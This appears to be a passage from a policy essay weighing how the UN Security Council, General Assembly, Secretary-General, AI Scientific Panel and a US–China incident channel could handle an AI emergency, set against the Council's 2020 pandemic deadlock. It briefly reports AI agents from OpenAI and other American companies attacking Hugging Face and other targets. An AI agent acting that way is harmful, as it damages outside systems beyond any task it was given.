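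An AI emergency is also less likely than Ebola or a terrorist attack to leave both leading powers free of blame. If a gang used an American model, China could criticise American regulation, and the United States could do the same to China if the model were Chinese. Trump's complaint about China spread to the WHO, and a complaint about the criminals could easily spread to the company whose model they used, and then to the country that let the company release it.

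OpenAI's conduct in July suggests a way to limit this. The company identified its own agents as the source of the attack within days, which removed much of the argument about where it had come from. If the American government backed such an admission after a more serious incident, the Council could write a text about repair and prevention without investigating the cause. China could still embarrass the United States, but it would gain less by demanding facts that Washington had already published.

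The 2020 delay is therefore a reason for pessimism mainly about emergencies in which a permanent member, or a close partner, looks responsible but won't accept that it is. The Council might do worse in those cases than in 2020, since the government with the veto would have to accept more in the text. In other cases it could act in days if members kept the text narrow. Before their leaders met in September 2026, the United States and China had also discussed notifying each other directly of serious AI incidents, according to Arab News, so they might deal with some emergencies between themselves before the other thirteen members saw a draft.

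## Which arrangements could work if the Council is blocked?

If a permanent member blocked the Security Council in an AI emergency, governments could still warn each other, gather facts and put pressure on whoever was responsible. No other UN body could order the United States or China to switch off a system. In the first hours, a direct warning between those two governments would probably help most, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for such warnings. The easiest way to improve the response in the following days would be to settle some of the disputed wording before a crisis begins.

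### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he presented this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that issue.

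Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at the White House later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Those communications could matter if one side's malfunctioning system looked like an attack to the other.

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. Either government could use the channel to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) explains. The wider dialogue would cover how each country tests advanced models before release, and was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Bessent described the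 channel as something the two governments were still building. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

The next round of talks may not have taken place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but there appears to be no public account of the meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after their meeting included that agreement.

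Even a fully staffed channel might have little information to pass on. Policy researchers Lee and Hedlin object in their commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries don't yet give their governments the information an alert would need. No US federal law specifically requires these companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

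China's government can demand far more from companies, but several agencies share supervision and some lack technical staff. Many of the country's best experts work at private institutes, which can't force a company to open its records.

The incidents of 2026 support this objection. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents, so the US government could hardly have warned anyone in time. Timely warning would be even harder for models that anyone can download. Lee and Hedlin point out that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can see much less of how people use the model. The developer might then be unable to report an attack any earlier than the victims could.

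That makes the channel less useful for warnings. Bessent described each government reporting on its own models, but a government under attack could also use the channel to ask what the other knew, without needing a company's report.

Such a line would probably not have been enough on its own in 2020. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 27 March, four days after Guterres's ceasefire appeal, and their governments went on blocking each other for three months. The Americans complained that China had withheld early information about the outbreak, although the International Health Regulations already required governments to notify the WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. A promise to notify works only if the government is willing to keep it when the news is embarrassing.

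A call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Neither government has announced any obligation to warn a third country, so the hospitals in the earlier hypothetical could go dark without warning even while Washington and Beijing were reassuring each other.

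### The emergency platform

Guterres proposed a much broader arrangement in March 2023. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene an "emergency platform" whenever a global shock was large enough. The platform would be a set of procedures rather than a new institution. The Secretary-General would consult the presidents of the Assembly and the Council, then bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and outside experts for a limited period and expect them to make specific commitments. Guterres's examples of shocks included pandemics and large-scale disruption in cyberspace, and many AI emergencies would therefore have qualified.

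The arrangement is attractive because nobody would have had to negotiate whether to meet. In an AI emergency, the companies that held the evidence could also have taken part from the start, which is unusual at the UN.

Governments kept only part of the "emergency platform" proposal in the Pact for the Future of September 2024. They defined a "complex global shock" as an event that severely disrupts a significant share of countries and people across several sectors, and they upheld the Secretary-General's role in convening a response. They dropped the platform's name and the standing authority, and asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing powers and in consultation with them. Some governments had worried about their sovereignty and a Secretary-General with too much discretion.

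The Secretary-General can still improvise. In March 2022, 18 days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Guterres announced a Global Crisis Response Group to deal with the war's effects on food, energy and finance. That is quick by UN standards but slow for an AI emergency, and a platform with rules agreed beforehand might have started sooner.

A platform would have done little for the ceasefire in 2020. The WHO was already there to coordinate the health response, and the Pact's definition does not cover armed conflict alone. A platform looks more promising for a large AI failure, because the Secretary-General could ask companies for facts and donors for help without a vote on who was to blame. However, the United States could decline to attend, and its companies might do the same.

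### What the Assembly can do after a veto

Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, the General Assembly can take up a threat to the peace when the permanent members disagree and the Council fails to act. If the Assembly isn't sitting, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from any nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's vote to request a session counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

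The procedure can work fast. Russia vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. The Council called the special session two days later, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia kept fighting, and the Assembly can only recommend, even when it uses the word "demands".

Going to the General Assembly would have met immediate obstacles in the spring of 2020. No permanent member had cast a veto, so governments could have argued about whether the Council had failed to act or was still negotiating. More seriously, the Assembly was still using its silence procedure, under which an objection from any of its 193 members could block a text. Mexico did get a resolution adopted under that procedure despite American opposition, but an Assembly resolution on the ceasefire would not have carried the five permanent members' influence over the warring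 parties.

The Assembly can also investigate. In December 2016, after repeated vetoes on Syria, it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body to collect evidence of serious crimes there. It could set up a similar inquiry into an AI incident without the Council's permission. That would take months, and the inquiry couldn't force an unwilling government or company to hand over its records, but it would answer one of the main questions left open by a vague emergency statement.

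Since April 2022, any veto in the Council has also required the Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, which makes a veto more public but doesn't overturn it.

Even if the rule had existed in May 2020, it would not have applied, because the United States only broke silence and nobody cast a veto. If France and Tunisia had called a vote and the United States had vetoed the text, the rule would have led to a debate among all UN members before the end of May. That strengthens the case for calling a vote. But the rule also gives a permanent member a little more reason to block a draft in private, where it doesn't have to explain itself. Permanent members have continued to cast vetoes since 2022, so a debate is evidently a weak deterrent.

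### The split vote of November 2026

In April 2020 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on the pandemic within four weeks of Guterres's appeal. Acting that quickly on AI would be much harder. In late November 2026 its Second Committee, where all members discuss economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The UN's press release gives 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian accounts such as Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) give 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

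72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that the title of Russia's draft resolution on AI expressed support for the UN's scientific panel on AI and its annual dialogue on AI governance. China, India and Brazil voted for the draft. Its sponsors wanted developing countries to have wider access to AI and opposed letting a few companies and states monopolise it. They left out military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft with Russia, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

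Opponents gave several reasons, and few of them were about whether AI needs international attention:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

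Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything. A Russian diplomat told Sputnik that Western countries were using pretexts to delay important decisions. Some supporters had doubts too. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue.

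Under ordinary voting, the draft passed despite 57 objections. But a resolution passed this way is a poor basis for emergency cooperation, since the country whose company runs the AI system may be among the objectors. The vote is also a weak measure of opinion on the panel, because most of the American allies that opposed the draft had supported the panel earlier in the year. A text sponsored by a small group of countries from different regions, like the six behind resolution 74/270, would have a better chance of broad support than one sponsored by Russia and North Korea.

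### A letter from the Secretary-General

Under Article 99 of the Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council's attention any matter he thinks may threaten international peace and security. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting. No member has to request the meeting, and permanent members cannot veto the referral.

Article 99 got the Council to meet quickly over the war in Gaza, but it gave Guterres no power over the outcome. He invoked it on 6 December 2023, and the Council met two days later. That same day, the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a humanitarian ceasefire, although thirteen members had voted for it.

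In 2020, a letter from Secretary-General Guterres under Article 99 might have brought the Council's first meeting on the pandemic forward by up to two weeks. The Council had been meeting by video since 24 March, but Guterres didn't brief it on the pandemic until 9 April. An earlier meeting might only have made the United States and China quarrel sooner, but support for the truces would have been most useful in the first half of April.

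In an AI emergency, the Secretary-General's power would add least if the affected countries were willing to ask for a meeting themselves, as any UN member can. It would add more if they depended on the government they suspected and were afraid to accuse it, or if the harm was so widespread that each country waited for another to speak first. The Secretary-General would need some basis for the letter, though, and early on might know only what companies had chosen to publish.

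The Secretary-General would also be confronting governments that can block a reappointment. The Council recommends candidates for the job, and permanent members can veto them, as the United States did in 1996 when Boutros Boutros-Ghali sought a second term. Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. A new Secretary-General hoping for reappointment would have more reason to avoid offending Washington or Beijing than Guterres had in 2023.

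### Could the Scientific Panel supply the facts?

The Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts to assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The resolution passed by consensus, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the European Union welcomed it as a sign that the UN remained relevant. The panel's main task is to write an annual report that summarises the evidence without prescribing policy. Its mandate covers only non-military AI.

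This schedule is slow for an emergency. The panel did publish an account of the Hugging Face breach, but about two months after the attack. The panel also has no right to enter a company or demand its records. Trump criticized the WHO for trusting what China disclosed in early 2020, and China could make the same complaint about a panel that relied on an American company's version of events.

The panel is already becoming contested. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and that its members had been chosen opaquely, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The American position had therefore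 hardened within six months of the consensus resolution, somewhat as it had towards the WHO in April 2020.

The panel's position may be less fragile than the WHO's was. The panel doesn't declare emergencies or advise governments on closing borders, and no president has blamed it for a disaster. The overwhelming vote in February also means that the United States is isolated on whether the panel should exist. But that vote would help little if the panel traced a serious attack to an American model. The United States would already have a reply, because it objected to the panel's selection months before the panel had any findings.

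The panel would be more persuasive if testing institutes in several countries examined the same records and published separately. If British and Chinese experts independently reached the panel's conclusion, the accused government would find it harder to blame the UN. The institutes would need a company or government to release the records, so the best preparation would be an agreement on who may see them.

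### The dispute over global oversight

The United States objects partly to who would do the overseeing. Lovelace told the Assembly that it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, because those governments wanted to impose their own vision of a surveillance society. The Russian draft gives this concern some support, since North Korea and Belarus were co-sponsoring a text about human rights in AI. The other objection concerns progress. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he conceded that some bad elements needed care, and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A country that believes this will see a badly designed global rule as harmful to everyone, including the people whom new medicines or better science would have helped.

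China's case starts with the risks that cross borders. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, told the Assembly in 2025 that AI's benefits depended on fair and inclusive international governance. Most governments have no leading AI company to regulate and no seat in a US–China channel, yet an American AI agent could enter an Australian government website. The gaps that Lee and Hedlin describe in American law also make it harder to argue that national oversight is enough.

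Each government's principles largely match its interests. Trump has said that the United States is far ahead in AI and intends to stay there, so it has the most to lose from common limits. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of protecting their technological lead through monopoly, CNews reports. China would gain from rules that widened access to American technology. Yet its ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their export-control list, partly to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly. That aim is reasonable, but it is in tension with the complaint about monopoly.

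The American objection is strongest against a body that could license models or order them shut down, and much weaker against a panel that only publishes assessments, because no one would have to cede authority to it. The Chinese case is strongest on warning and helping countries that an emergency might affect. It is much weaker as an argument that a UN body could competently supervise the leading laboratories, and Xi did not offer to open Chinese laboratories to outside inspectors when he appealed for coordination.

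Bessent's plan to exchange alerts and testing methods fits both positions because each government would inform the other without giving it any authority. Arrangements like this are the most likely to survive a crisis, but they would disappoint anyone who wanted an independent check on both countries.

### Wording agreed before a crisis

Council members could draft the difficult sentences of an emergency resolution in advance. Any member could start now, though an elected member with no large AI industry might be best placed to do it. Judging by the hypothetical emergency, the drafting could begin with the sentences that name the incident, request information and refer to expert bodies.

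The main advantage of agreeing on terms before an incident is that neither government knows whose system will fail, so each has some reason to accept terms it could live with as either accuser or accused. This reasoning has limits, because the United States may expect to be accused more often after American companies' agents caused the best-known breaches of 2026. Even so, neutral wording is easier to agree on before anyone has used a hostile phrase.

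The naming of COVID-19 suggests that such preparation can make a dispute easier to end. In 2015 the WHO advised against naming diseases after places, and on 11 February 2020 it chose the name COVID-19. The two governments still argued over the name in the Council's talks a month later, but they had a neutral one available once they wanted to stop. They had no similarly neutral wording for referring to the WHO until June.

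Drafters of an AI resolution could copy the June solution and write that the Council had "considered" an Assembly resolution. They should choose the August 2025 resolution that created the Scientific Panel, because the United States let it pass. The Russian text of November 2026 would be a bad choice even if the full Assembly adopted it, because 57 governments voted against it in committee. Russia or China might insist on citing the newer text, which is a good reason to agree early on which resolution to cite.

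Council members can reject language they have accepted before. In 2020 the United States and China each resisted an idea they had accepted in the 2018 resolution on Ebola. Five of the ten elected members also leave the Council every year, so someone would have to maintain support for a prepared text. But passages copied from resolution 2532 helped the Council agree quickly on vaccines in 2021. Preparing a text takes a few weeks of diplomats' time, and even if members reopened it in a crisis, they would have fewer sentences to argue about.

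The table compares the arrangements against the main failures of 2020. The entries are judgements about what each arrangement would probably have done if it had existed and worked as intended.

| Arrangement | Likely speed | Late first meeting | Dispute over origin and blame | Dispute over naming the WHO | One government could stop the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Hours, once it is running | No effect | Might have eased it, if each side believed the other | Avoids it, because no third body is involved | Needs no text, but either side can stay silent |
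| Emergency platform, as proposed in 2023 | Days | Another place to meet early | Little effect | No effect | Needs no agreed text to convene |
| Emergency special session of the Assembly | Days after a veto | No effect | Could order an inquiry, which would take months | A majority could choose the wording | Cured in normal voting, but not under the 2020 silence procedure |
| Debate after a veto | Within ten working days of a veto | No effect | Might have made it louder | No effect | Makes a vetoing government explain itself; doesn't cover broken silence |
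| Article 99 | About two days | Cured | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Scientific Panel | Weeks or months | No effect | Might narrow it, given access to records | Could cause a similar dispute | No effect |
| Wording agreed in advance | Ready at once | No effect | Supplies a neutral name | Probably shortened, if members kept to the wording | Still possible, with less left to dispute |
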